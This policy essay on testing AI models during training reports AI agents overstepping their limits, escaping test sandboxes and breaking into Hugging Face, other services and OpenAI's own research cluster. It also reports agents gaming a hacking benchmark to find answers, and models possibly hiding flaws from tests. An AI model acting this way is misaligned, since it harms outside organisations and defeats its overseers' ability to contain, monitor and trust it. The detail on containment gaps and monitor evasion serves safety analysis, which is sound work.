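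A government could afford eight teams, although it might struggle to hire them. The calculation also depends on every test during training being as thorough as the one before use. The EU's code of practice has companies run light tests themselves, which takes little of the regulator's time until something looks wrong. Limited capacity is therefore a better argument against having officials run every checkpoint test than against requiring companies to run them.

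Safety cases need capable reviewers too. A reviewer of a case for a training run has to understand the sandbox, the monitoring and the training tasks as well as the model. Every company builds these differently, so the government cannot apply one set of tests to all of them.

The other practical worry is that lawmakers will write today's tests into rules and not update them as the technology changes. California's compute threshold is already out of date. Lehane wants national regulation that can "evolve as the technology does", and says harmonising state laws should not freeze their requirements.

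Testing only before release does not remove this danger, because a law that requires a poor test once can remain in force just as long as a law that requires it four times during training. In either case, lawmakers can set in statute when tests must happen and let an agency update the tests. Safety cases are more flexible, because each developer chooses the evidence that suits its training run. But that flexibility will make it harder for outsiders to compare companies' safety cases or notice when standards slip.

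### When the finished model conceals a flaw

The argument for testing only before use depends on whether the developer can show that the finished model lacks a given flaw. That is much harder if training has taught the model to hide it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of training runs end with a serious flaw in the model, and that the final tests catch 90% of these flaws and never raise a false alarm. About 0.5% of the models that pass are then flawed. But suppose testers found such a flaw at a checkpoint, and half of the flaws found this way survive the rest of training. If the finished model passes the same final tests, the chance that it is flawed is about 9% rather than 0.5%. If the model has also learned to behave well in tests, so that the final tests catch the flaw only 20% of the time, the chance is about 44%.

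If the final tests were perfect, the checkpoint result would add nothing to what they showed about flaws in the finished model, though testing only before use would still not address any harm done earlier. If the final tests are weaker, the history of the run becomes important evidence about the model people use. The last figure describes a possibility, not a known failure, but OpenAI takes the more general problem seriously enough to include metagaming in its guidelines.

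### Four questions of fact

Supporters of scheduled tests during training, of safety cases before each training stage, and of testing only before use all want developers to catch dangerous models in time. They would disagree on four questions that evidence can help settle.

There is little reason to regulate training beyond testing the finished model unless a model can cause serious harm before anyone puts it to use. If it can, the best response depends on how the harm would happen. A safety case directly addresses weak containment, while checkpoint tests are better suited to finding an ability that nobody expected and that the containment was not designed to handle.

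The argument for scheduled tests during training depends on testers being able to learn something from an unfinished model that they could not learn from the finished one. Defenders of testing only before use can accept that checkpoints contain some extra information, as long as it would rarely change a decision about the model that people use.

The strength of each case also depends on whether developers change course when they find a problem during training. If they reliably pause and fix it on their own, guidelines like OpenAI's may be enough, and a legal duty would mostly add paperwork. If they act only after an incident becomes public, someone outside the company needs the power to block further training.

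Finally, the case for frequent tests depends on how much time and work they take. A checkpoint test that takes a few hours while training continues is worth running even if it seldom finds anything. If each useful test takes weeks of skilled work, a company might improve safety more by strengthening its containment or by testing the finished model more thoroughly. The comparison also has to include the resources used by the alternative, continuous monitoring, which Constantin reported had a compute overhead of about 20% at OpenAI.

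## Escape and theft before release, and what extra testing adds to the risk

A model can do harm before its developer releases it, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. But the break-in happened during a safety test, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have, so it is also evidence that testing carries its own risks. An unfinished model can also be worth stealing, and each outsider who gets access for a test gives a thief another possible way in.

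### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks that involve exploiting software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. Agents (copies of a model that work on tasks with tools) running the unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that some customers already had, was less involved.

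On July 8 the agents got onto the internet from a test environment that was supposed to keep them offline. Three days later they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited private data and gained access to the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents had also taken control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing provider. On July 13 they turned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster.

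Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models hacked Hugging Face and four other services. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) says more narrowly that the models got into one account on each of the four services but did not compromise the services themselves. It says the models only read information in two of the accounts.

OpenAI took 11 days to notice the activity, through a security alert on July 19, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, begun containing it and announced it publicly, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI was not running its monitors for models' written reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident,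 so the monitor might do worse on a different kind of escape.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI found no larger plan behind it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Many agents already had the correct flag but wrongly believed that the grader also required proof of how they had found it. They kept going for days without improving their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

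METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. That period includes the break-in, but not the six days the agents then spent attacking OpenAI's network or the weeks of training in May and June when agents first got online without permission.

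### Incidents at outside testers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened in an outside company's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. The models ran without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, and in one case a fictional target shared its name with a real website.

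A very similar case involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website as though it were part of the exercise. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, so Anthropic's three incidents may well have happened there. None of these models had to break out of a sandbox, because there was already a way out.

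The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could work under conditions close to those of a real attacker, downloading tools while they tried to break into a simulated network. It told them which systems they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. The institute later counted 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise. In two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services that it did not need for the task. The other 17 involved another company's models. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in these tests.

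The institute started the tests on July 25, noticed the activity on July 28, and then contained it within about an hour. This was much faster than OpenAI, but the agents still had up to three days, even at a government body whose main job is testing dangerous models.

### How far these cases show danger before release

The institute's case shows what capable models may do without their usual safeguards. It does not directly show that an unreleased model can do harm, since Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already had users in July. But it is relevant to checkpoints because a model in training often lacks the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, says that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training.

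After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the computer systems around it. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A checkpoint tested without them can therefore be far more dangerous than the same model in a product.

Escapes can also happen during training, without any safety test. Agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26, during reinforcement learning, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the September 20 escape also happened in training, during a search task. Cancelling every safety test would not have prevented either escape.

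Internal use is another source of danger before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited number of staff used it. OpenAI's tests before that deployment had not covered these failures, and the company paused access. This case supports the premise that harm can come before release, but it gives little support to a testing mandate, since OpenAI's tests had missed the problem.

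By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Some of that activity may have been trivial or involved released models, but with so many organisations notified, it is hard to argue that only released models need oversight.

So far the known harm has been modest. The intruders were looking for test answers, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had much the same access if their goal had been to destroy something.

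### How much risk a test adds

More testing gives a model more chances to escape. Suppose a developer gives a model each ExploitGym task ten times, or 8,980 attempts in all. If one attempt in 10,000 leads to a serious effort to break out, and the sandbox stops 90% of those efforts, the chance of at least one escape is about 9%. If the developer repeats the whole test at six checkpoints, the chance rises to about 42%. Adding a second barrier that independently stops 90% of the remaining efforts lowers the six-checkpoint figure to about 5%. Under these assumptions, six tests with two barriers are safer than one test with a single barrier.

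Real barriers are rarely independent. The agents at OpenAI got past several controls by combining weaknesses, and learning how one barrier works may help a model get past the next. The calculation still suggests that the quality of containment matters more than whether a developer tests once or six times.

Testing also involves fewer attempts than training. If a model tried to get around its network restrictions in 0.05% of attempts, as Mythos Preview did, it would do so 150 times in 300,000 training attempts and four or five times in one round of 8,980 test attempts. A full training run has far more than 300,000 attempts, so even six rounds of testing would make up a small share of the total.

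However, a hacking test is more dangerous per attempt. Testers tell the model to break into systems, with fewer safeguards in place, and often on tasks where every ordinary approach fails. Anthropic says that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to lead to such incidents because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Most of the extra risk from a testing mandate would come from this kind of test.

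Many other tests carry little risk of escape. A model needs no tools to answer questions about biology. For propensity tests, a developer can have a second model imitate the tools, so that nothing the tested model does reaches a real computer. Anthropic used this method on a model it had deliberately trained on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model attacked what it took to be other companies' systems, which the second model had made up. However, a capable model may notice the imitation and behave differently.

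A developer could therefore run low-risk tests at many checkpoints and reserve realistic hacking tests for a few. It could also keep some protections on during a hacking test. The 100-fold drop that OpenAI measured came from the product's instructions and software, which are separate from the classifiers that block hacking requests. A tester might be able to switch off only the classifiers, though someone would have to check that the remaining protections did not lower the score.

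### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after setting conditions for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it says it follows the same conditions itself. The conditions correspond closely to what went wrong over the summer.

| Condition | What went wrong without it |
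|---|---|
| Check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access | A test environment had an internet connection by mistake |
| Have the model try to escape before the real test, under close supervision | OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that staff did not know about |
| Confirm that each task is solvable in principle | OpenAI's agents cheated mostly on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved |
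| Tell the model what it may and may not do | The AI Security Institute's agents had no rules for using the internet |
| Monitor in real time, and end any attempt that goes out of bounds | OpenAI took 11 days to notice, and the institute up to three |

By default, the only connection out of the sandbox should lead to the model itself, which stays on the developer's computers. Trial escape attempts should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic wants partners to spend a long time on these trials because a real evaluation can involve thousands of attempts, and a short trial may miss weaknesses that the model would find over that many.

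Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false, and a model relying on it may treat any website it reaches as part of a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models did something like this in July, interpreting signs of a real connection in ways that let them keep treating the exercise as simulated.

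Some of these conditions make tests less informative. Cutting off the internet removes tools that a real attacker would have, so a test may understate what the model could do in real use. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the tester judge that they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Clear instructions do no harm in a test of ability, but they weaken a test of whether the model would respect unstated boundaries.

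A rule that test tasks must be solvable becomes harder to meet as models improve. The most worrying hacking ability would be one that human experts lack, and testing for it might require tasks that nobody has solved. Testers could plant a weakness so that they know a solution exists, or reward the model for reporting that it is stuck. OpenAI is moving toward the second approach by training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

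Anthropic can enforce its conditions by withholding its models from testers who refuse them. This is reasonable for a company protecting the public from its own product, but it also lets the company set the terms for outside testing of its models. If a law required outside tests, a regulator would need to set the safety conditions, because a developer could otherwise set conditions that blocked tests it disliked.

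### Securing the training environment

Developers also have to secure training environments, whether or not anyone requires more tests. OpenAI's October account describes training and evaluation in an "offline world" inside several layers of isolation. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the models now use a stored version of the web instead of the live internet.

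A stored copy gives a model what it needs for ordinary research tasks, so fewer tasks require a live connection, but the surrounding barriers still have to work. The task in which a model escaped on September 20 already used a stored copy, and the model found a gap in the restrictions meant to confine it to that copy.

OpenAI therefore used its strongest models and large amounts of computing power to attack those barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers with extra protection), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be separate. The day before OpenAI published its account, KSL reports, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on October 1.

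These results are encouraging in one sense, because it is better to find weaknesses in a deliberate search than during a training run. They also suggest that a sandbox may not be secure even if it passed its latest test. Since the model keeps improving during a run, the developer could repeat the attack with a recent checkpoint. That would be a checkpoint evaluation meant to test the sandbox as much as the model.

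Anthropic has added a classifier that detects attempts to escape from its higher-risk training environments. It built a similar one for tests. The test version blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The training version needed changes so that it would not teach the model to evade it. This problem is specific to training, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid being caught instead of learning not to escape.

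### What a thief would get from a checkpoint

OpenAI noted in an older post about its infrastructure that weights are valuable because they contain the results of an expensive training run in a file that someone can copy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company also acknowledged that models have to be online for research as well as for products, which exposes them to attack. A developer can't keep a model in secure offline storage while thousands of chips are training it.

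An intermediate checkpoint is worth less than the finished model, but a thief could complete the training. Suppose a developer's run takes 60 days and someone steals the checkpoint from day 45. A thief with a tenth of the developer's computing power could finish the training in 150 days, instead of the 600 needed to start from scratch. A checkpoint from day 10 would save only 100 of those 600 days. Theft therefore matters most late in a run, when tests are also likely to be most informative.

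The thief would not have to reproduce the developer's post-training exactly, and much of the general method is public, thanks to open models such as Olmo 3. A thief would still need training tasks, skilled staff and a lot of hardware, so governments and large companies are better placed than a small criminal group. Delay also reduces the value of a stolen checkpoint. If training efficiency tripled every year, the computation needed to build an equivalent model from scratch would fall by more than a third during those 150 days.

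A thief who wanted to use the model for attacks might not bother to finish training it. A checkpoint from before safety training may never have learned to refuse dangerous requests, and one from the middle of post-training or later may already be a capable agent. The thief also avoids a released model's safeguards, such as classifiers and account bans, because these run on the developer's computers, separately from the weights.

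A checkpoint's lack of safety training adds less risk than it might seem to, though. Anyone who steals the finished model's weights also escapes the external safeguards, and a skilled thief could probably train away many of the model's refusals. Stealing a checkpoint instead would save them that step. The lack of safety training matters more with a less skilled thief, whom the checkpoint might help with requests the finished model would refuse.

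Anthropic now also plans for its own models breaking out of its systems and for attackers using models to break in. In a security drive that began in April, it reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI expects models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

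### Security levels for weights

The usual scale for the protection of model weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who try opportunistic attacks. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of the world's leading cyber powers, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable of them.

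Companies have used the scale mostly to set targets. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could help significantly with biological or cyber attacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The protections were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state-backed attackers, so Anthropic was not claiming to have reached level 4.

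More recent statements are harder to place on the scale. Anthropic's August post and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident both list many new security measures, but neither gives a RAND level, and outsiders cannot judge from the lists which attackers the measures would stop. The agents at OpenAI gained full control of a research cluster, which suggests that its protection then was well below what level 4 requires. However, a research cluster may have weaker protection than the systems that store the most valuable weights.

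A rule on checkpoint testing could require a developer to reach one of these levels before a training run begins, since a test that reveals a dangerous ability on day 45 comes too late if someone stole the model on day 44. The same level would also have to apply wherever a tester keeps a copy, because a developer at level 4 gains little from its security if it sends the weights to an evaluator at level 2.

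### Three ways to give evaluators access

The risk from outside testing depends heavily on how much access the evaluator has to the model. The evaluator may send tests for the developer to run, query the model remotely, or hold a copy of the weights.

| | Developer runs the tests | Evaluator has remote access | Evaluator holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the developer | Records of the test | The model's replies, ideally with its reasoning | The whole model |
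| Main new exposure | An outsider's code runs on the developer's systems | A stolen login, or copying of replies in bulk | Theft from the evaluator |
| What the evaluator can do | Run tests chosen in advance | Follow up on odd results | Also study the model's inner workings and train it further |
| Can the developer end access? | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody has made another copy |

Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit in a few sentences. Bulk secrets include training data and large collections of a model's written reasoning, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. A developer can protect these by doing all the analysis on its own computers and limiting how much data leaves them. Short secrets include a model's design or an improvement to its training algorithm. An evaluator can remember these, so limiting data doesn't protect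 them and developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements.

Weights are valuable mainly in bulk, so limiting outgoing data is quite an effective defense against theft. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and copying it at one megabit per second would take 185 days. The records of an audit with 2,300 sessions of 100,000 tokens each take up about 0.9 gigabytes, which the same connection could send in about two hours. A developer can therefore give testers the capacity they need while keeping it far too low for anyone to steal the model quickly.

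The limit protects the model's reasoning less well. Those 0.9 gigabytes contain 230 million tokens, which might be enough to help a competitor imitate some of the model's abilities. Apollo thinks keeping the records on machines the developer controls would remove most of this risk. The evaluator could read them there and take away only its conclusions and a few examples.

Checkpoint tests reveal little of the second kind of secret, because the evaluator doesn't need to see training data or algorithms. But a test result can itself be a secret, and one short enough to leak in a sentence. A rival or an investor would pay well to learn that a half-trained model already beats every released model at hacking. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict who receives such results, although the same restriction could keep bad news from a regulator.

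If the developer runs the tests itself, it has to let outsiders' code into its own systems. Apollo suggests having AI agents scan the code first. Having the developer run the tests exposes the least to outsiders, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran them properly and returned everything.

Giving evaluators copies of the weights is hard to justify for routine tests. Suppose the chance of theft in a given year is 1% at the developer and 3% at each evaluator. If three evaluators hold copies, the chance that someone steals the model is nearly 10%. Some research, such as studying the model's inner workings, requires direct work on the weights. The evaluator's staff can do that at the developer's site or on the developer's machines, without taking a copy.

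Remote access protects the weights but does not contain the model's actions. In the tests at Irregular and the AI Security Institute, the models acted through computers that the testers had set up, and those computers gave them a route to the internet. A safer arrangement would let the evaluator choose the tests and question the model directly, while the model's tools run in a sandbox that the developer provides and both sides have checked. After OpenAI's experience in July, the evaluator should not just take the developer's word that the sandbox is secure.

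## What a test of an unfinished model can show

Extra tests and outside access are worth their risks only if testers learn something they would otherwise learn too late or not at all. How much they can learn depends on the stage of training. A pretraining checkpoint needs preparation before its test scores are informative, and even then they give only a likely lower bound on the finished model's abilities. A reinforcement learning checkpoint already works as an assistant or agent, so testers can examine it almost as they would the finished model.

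### Why an early checkpoint looks weaker than it is

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. If a tester types "Find the security flaw in this program", the model may write a second exercise instead of looking for the flaw, because one exercise often follows another in its training data. It also has little practice using tools. A realistic hacking test takes dozens of steps in which the model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. A pretrained model may make no progress on such a test even if it could describe the attack accurately.

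A high learning rate also lowers an unfinished model's test scores. Each step of training changes the weights slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the change. Developers usually keep the rate high for most of pretraining, since large changes bring fast progress, and lower it near the end. The weights keep overshooting a good solution while the rate is high, then settle once it falls. A checkpoint from the middle of the run therefore scores lower than it would after a short period of training at a falling rate, and scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next.

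### Preparing a checkpoint for a test

Developers traditionally correct for the high learning rate with a side run. They copy the checkpoint, train the copy a little further while lowering the rate towards zero, and then test it. The main run continues from the original checkpoint at the high rate. Each test needs its own side run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from Nvidia, describes such runs as the conventional way to judge a model's quality partway through pretraining.

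Averaging several recent checkpoints, weight by weight, has much the same effect without further training. Each checkpoint is the previous one plus the latest batch of changes. If four checkpoints are averaged, all four contain the first batch, three contain the second, two the third and one the fourth. The average therefore includes the batches at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of their full size, much as if the developer had lowered the learning rate in stages. *WSM* (2025) works out the general relationship and converts different ways of lowering the rate into matching averages. The match is only approximate, because in a side run, shrinking one batch would have altered the batches after it.

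*Nemotron 3 Super* reports that while the learning rate was constant, averaged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones across 12 benchmarks. The gap narrowed once the rate began to fall, as expected if averaging has much the same effect as lowering the rate. The comparison used the best average at each point, chosen after the scores were known, which probably overstates the benefit slightly. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found the same pattern in experiments that included a speech recognition model. Averaging helped substantially when the rate had fallen little or not at all, but hardly helped once it had reached zero.

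Averaging checkpoints also makes the scores more stable. *MaP* (2025) treats each checkpoint as an ideal set of weights plus random noise. If the noise in N checkpoints is independent, averaging them divides its variance by N, so averaging ten checkpoints cuts the typical size of the noise by about two thirds. The real gain is probably smaller because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training history. If the noise in any two checkpoints had a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten would cut its typical size by only about a quarter.

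Neither method teaches the model to follow instructions or use tools, so the developer gives the prepared copy some brief post-training before the tester runs the test. This might include training on requests paired with good answers and on records of successful tool use, perhaps followed by a little reinforcement learning. Every checkpoint has to be prepared the same way, or a higher score may only mean that the preparation improved. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that outside auditors could use a similar extra round of training to bring out abilities that a developer had deliberately hidden.

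Brief post-training brings out only part of the capability that full post-training would. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A tester who gave a model like o3 only GPT-4o's kind of post-training could have underestimated it by about 20 points. Brief post-training is probably a much bigger source of error than the learning rate.

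A high score on a prepared pretraining checkpoint is a real warning, since further training will usually raise it. A low score is only weak reassurance, so a developer that finds nothing alarming at the end of pretraining still has to test again during post-training.

### Testing during reinforcement learning

Once reinforcement learning is well under way, the model follows requests and uses tools, so the tester needs no preparation beyond the usual elicitation. Developers also tend to make much smaller changes to the weights at this stage, so the learning rate is less of a concern. The main limitation is that the result goes out of date as training continues.

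Incomplete safety training can make a model look worse in a test of propensity than the version people will eventually use. But it often helps in a test of capability, because refusals won't mask the abilities of a model that hasn't learned to refuse. Apollo Research points out that developers already test such versions for dangerous abilities, although nobody will ever use them. If a model can't help with a biological weapon even before it has learned to refuse, that is stronger evidence of safety than a finished model's refusals, which an attacker might get around.

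Early tests can also be safer to run. Apollo raises the possibility of a model so capable and so misaligned that testing it would be dangerous, because it might escape during the test. If the misalignment developed before the ability to escape, testers could have found it at an earlier checkpoint without taking that risk, but nobody can guarantee that the two will appear in that order.

### Forecasting what the finished model will do

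A developer can also try to predict how the finished model will perform from smaller models or from how training has gone so far. Loss is the easiest measure to predict. If a model gives probability q to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln q. The developer averages this over text the model has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average, so it carries the same information. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%.

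Loss falls smoothly as training computation grows, often close to the curve L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the computation, and E is the loss that remains however much computation is used. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the computation removes about 11% of the loss above E. A developer can estimate E, A and α from smaller runs before a large one, then check during the large run whether the model's loss is below the curve.

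Specific abilities are harder to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes two approaches. The simpler one predicts a benchmark score directly from training computation or release date. The other predicts a general measure of ability, such as a rating, and then converts it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

The shape of that curve makes forecasts least precise while an ability is developing quickly, so they often fail when they matter most. On a standard S-curve, an error of half a unit near the bottom might change the predicted score only from 1.8% to 2.9%. In the middle, the same error changes it from 50% to 62%.

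Some abilities also develop less regularly than others. Researchers used small models to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight benchmarks. Their predictions came within 2 points on four of the benchmarks but missed by 6.9 points on average on the other four, where scores also varied a good deal between neighbouring checkpoints.

### When a sudden jump is real

Smooth progress can look like a sudden jump because of how testers score it. If an attack has 20 steps and all of them have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts. The completion rate rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Testers who also record how far each attempt got will see the improvement earlier than those who record only completed attacks.

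Multiple-choice tests produce a different kind of jump. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 30% gets the question right if the other three answers have about 23% each, but wrong if one of them has 40%. Its score can therefore jump or stay flat for reasons that have little to do with how much it has learned about the correct answer. Testers can reduce this problem by recording the probability of each answer as well as the model's final choice.

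The risk rises sharply when attacks start to succeed, even if the attacker was already good at 19 of the 20 steps, which makes it slightly misleading to call the first kind of jump an artefact of scoring. But testers could have predicted the rise from partial scores, so there is a good case for requiring them on long tasks.

Other jumps come from a change in training method, and no scoring rule would smooth them out. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on Anthropic's figures, reports that the early reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127. Nobody could have predicted the higher score from GPT-4o's pretraining alone.

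### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed in late 2026 about how far a measure from pretraining can substitute for tests of ability. On November 22, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He proposed it as one basis for shared limits like those Altman and Brockman called for eight days later.

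He also published figures that OpenAI had kept private. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports an overall fall from about 0.99 to under 0.8.

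Pachocki expects major new abilities when the measure falls to around 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months, compared with four and a half years at the old rate. But he cannot tell which abilities will appear. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as adding that "we may not be testing for them today". Even the measure's main advocate therefore treats it as a sign of new abilities that must still be identified by other means.

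The figures may exaggerate the acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He also reports that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text, and mentions a concern that it did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

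Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published his company's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't capture the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3 because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, even though o3 was more capable, scoring 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

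Kaplan also objects that developers could cheat. As 凤凰网 describes it, they could change the training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero. Its loss is then infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

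Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

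Comparing loss between companies is also difficult, though this is probably solvable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage, one that divides it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, and one that divides it into 130 has an average of 0.69. The second model would look far closer to a limit without predicting the passage any better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test text.

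Larsen and colleagues still support limits on perplexity, if a reasonable third party enforces them, but prefer other ways of slowing development. Kaplan's objections are strong against using loss as the only limit, but weaker against using it to decide when to run other tests. Differences in tokens matter little when a company compares a model with its own earlier models, and the company has less to gain from worsening the figure if the only consequence of a better one is an extra test.

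Even as a trigger for tests, loss works only for part of the training run. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training. A rule that required tests only when loss fell would have required very few in those years. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on computation also largely assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer. Pretraining has since sped up again, but companies still use reinforcement learning, so a sensible rule would need separate triggers for the two stages.

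### Telling a real change from noise

Checkpoint tests are often meant to show whether a model has changed since the last one, and this takes more tasks than people tend to expect. Say the model passes half of the tasks at one checkpoint and the tester wants to notice a change of 5 percentage points by the next. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the "5% level") and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change of that size (80% "power"). The number of tasks needed at each checkpoint is then roughly

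n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the pass rate, d is the change, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve for those two requirements. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the answer is about 1,570.

| Change the tester wants to notice | Independent tasks per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 10 points | About 390 |
| 20 points | About 100 |

Detecting a change half as large requires four times as many tasks. ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running before the Hugging Face break-in, has 898 tasks, which is enough to detect a change of about 6.6 points from a 50% pass rate. Many tests of dangerous abilities have far fewer tasks because experts have to write each one. These smaller tests can detect a large jump but not a gradual rise.

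The tasks also have to be independent. If they come in groups of five similar tasks, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, 1,570 tasks provide only as much information as about 520 independent ones. Running the same task ten times helps to measure the model's success on that task, but it is not a substitute for running nine new tasks.

Testers can save effort by using the same tasks at both checkpoints and looking only at those where the results differ. If the results differ on 20% of the tasks, about 620 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point change. This is one reason to keep the same tests throughout a run, although some of them have to stay out of the training data.

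Adding more tasks does not reduce the random variation between checkpoints. With 1,570 tasks per checkpoint, a tester using a 5% significance level will flag differences of about 3.5 points or more. If each checkpoint's true ability also varies randomly by about 2 points, differences that large will appear about 30% of the time even though the model has not really changed. Averaging ten checkpoints before each test would reduce this to about 8%, if the random variation were independent across checkpoints.

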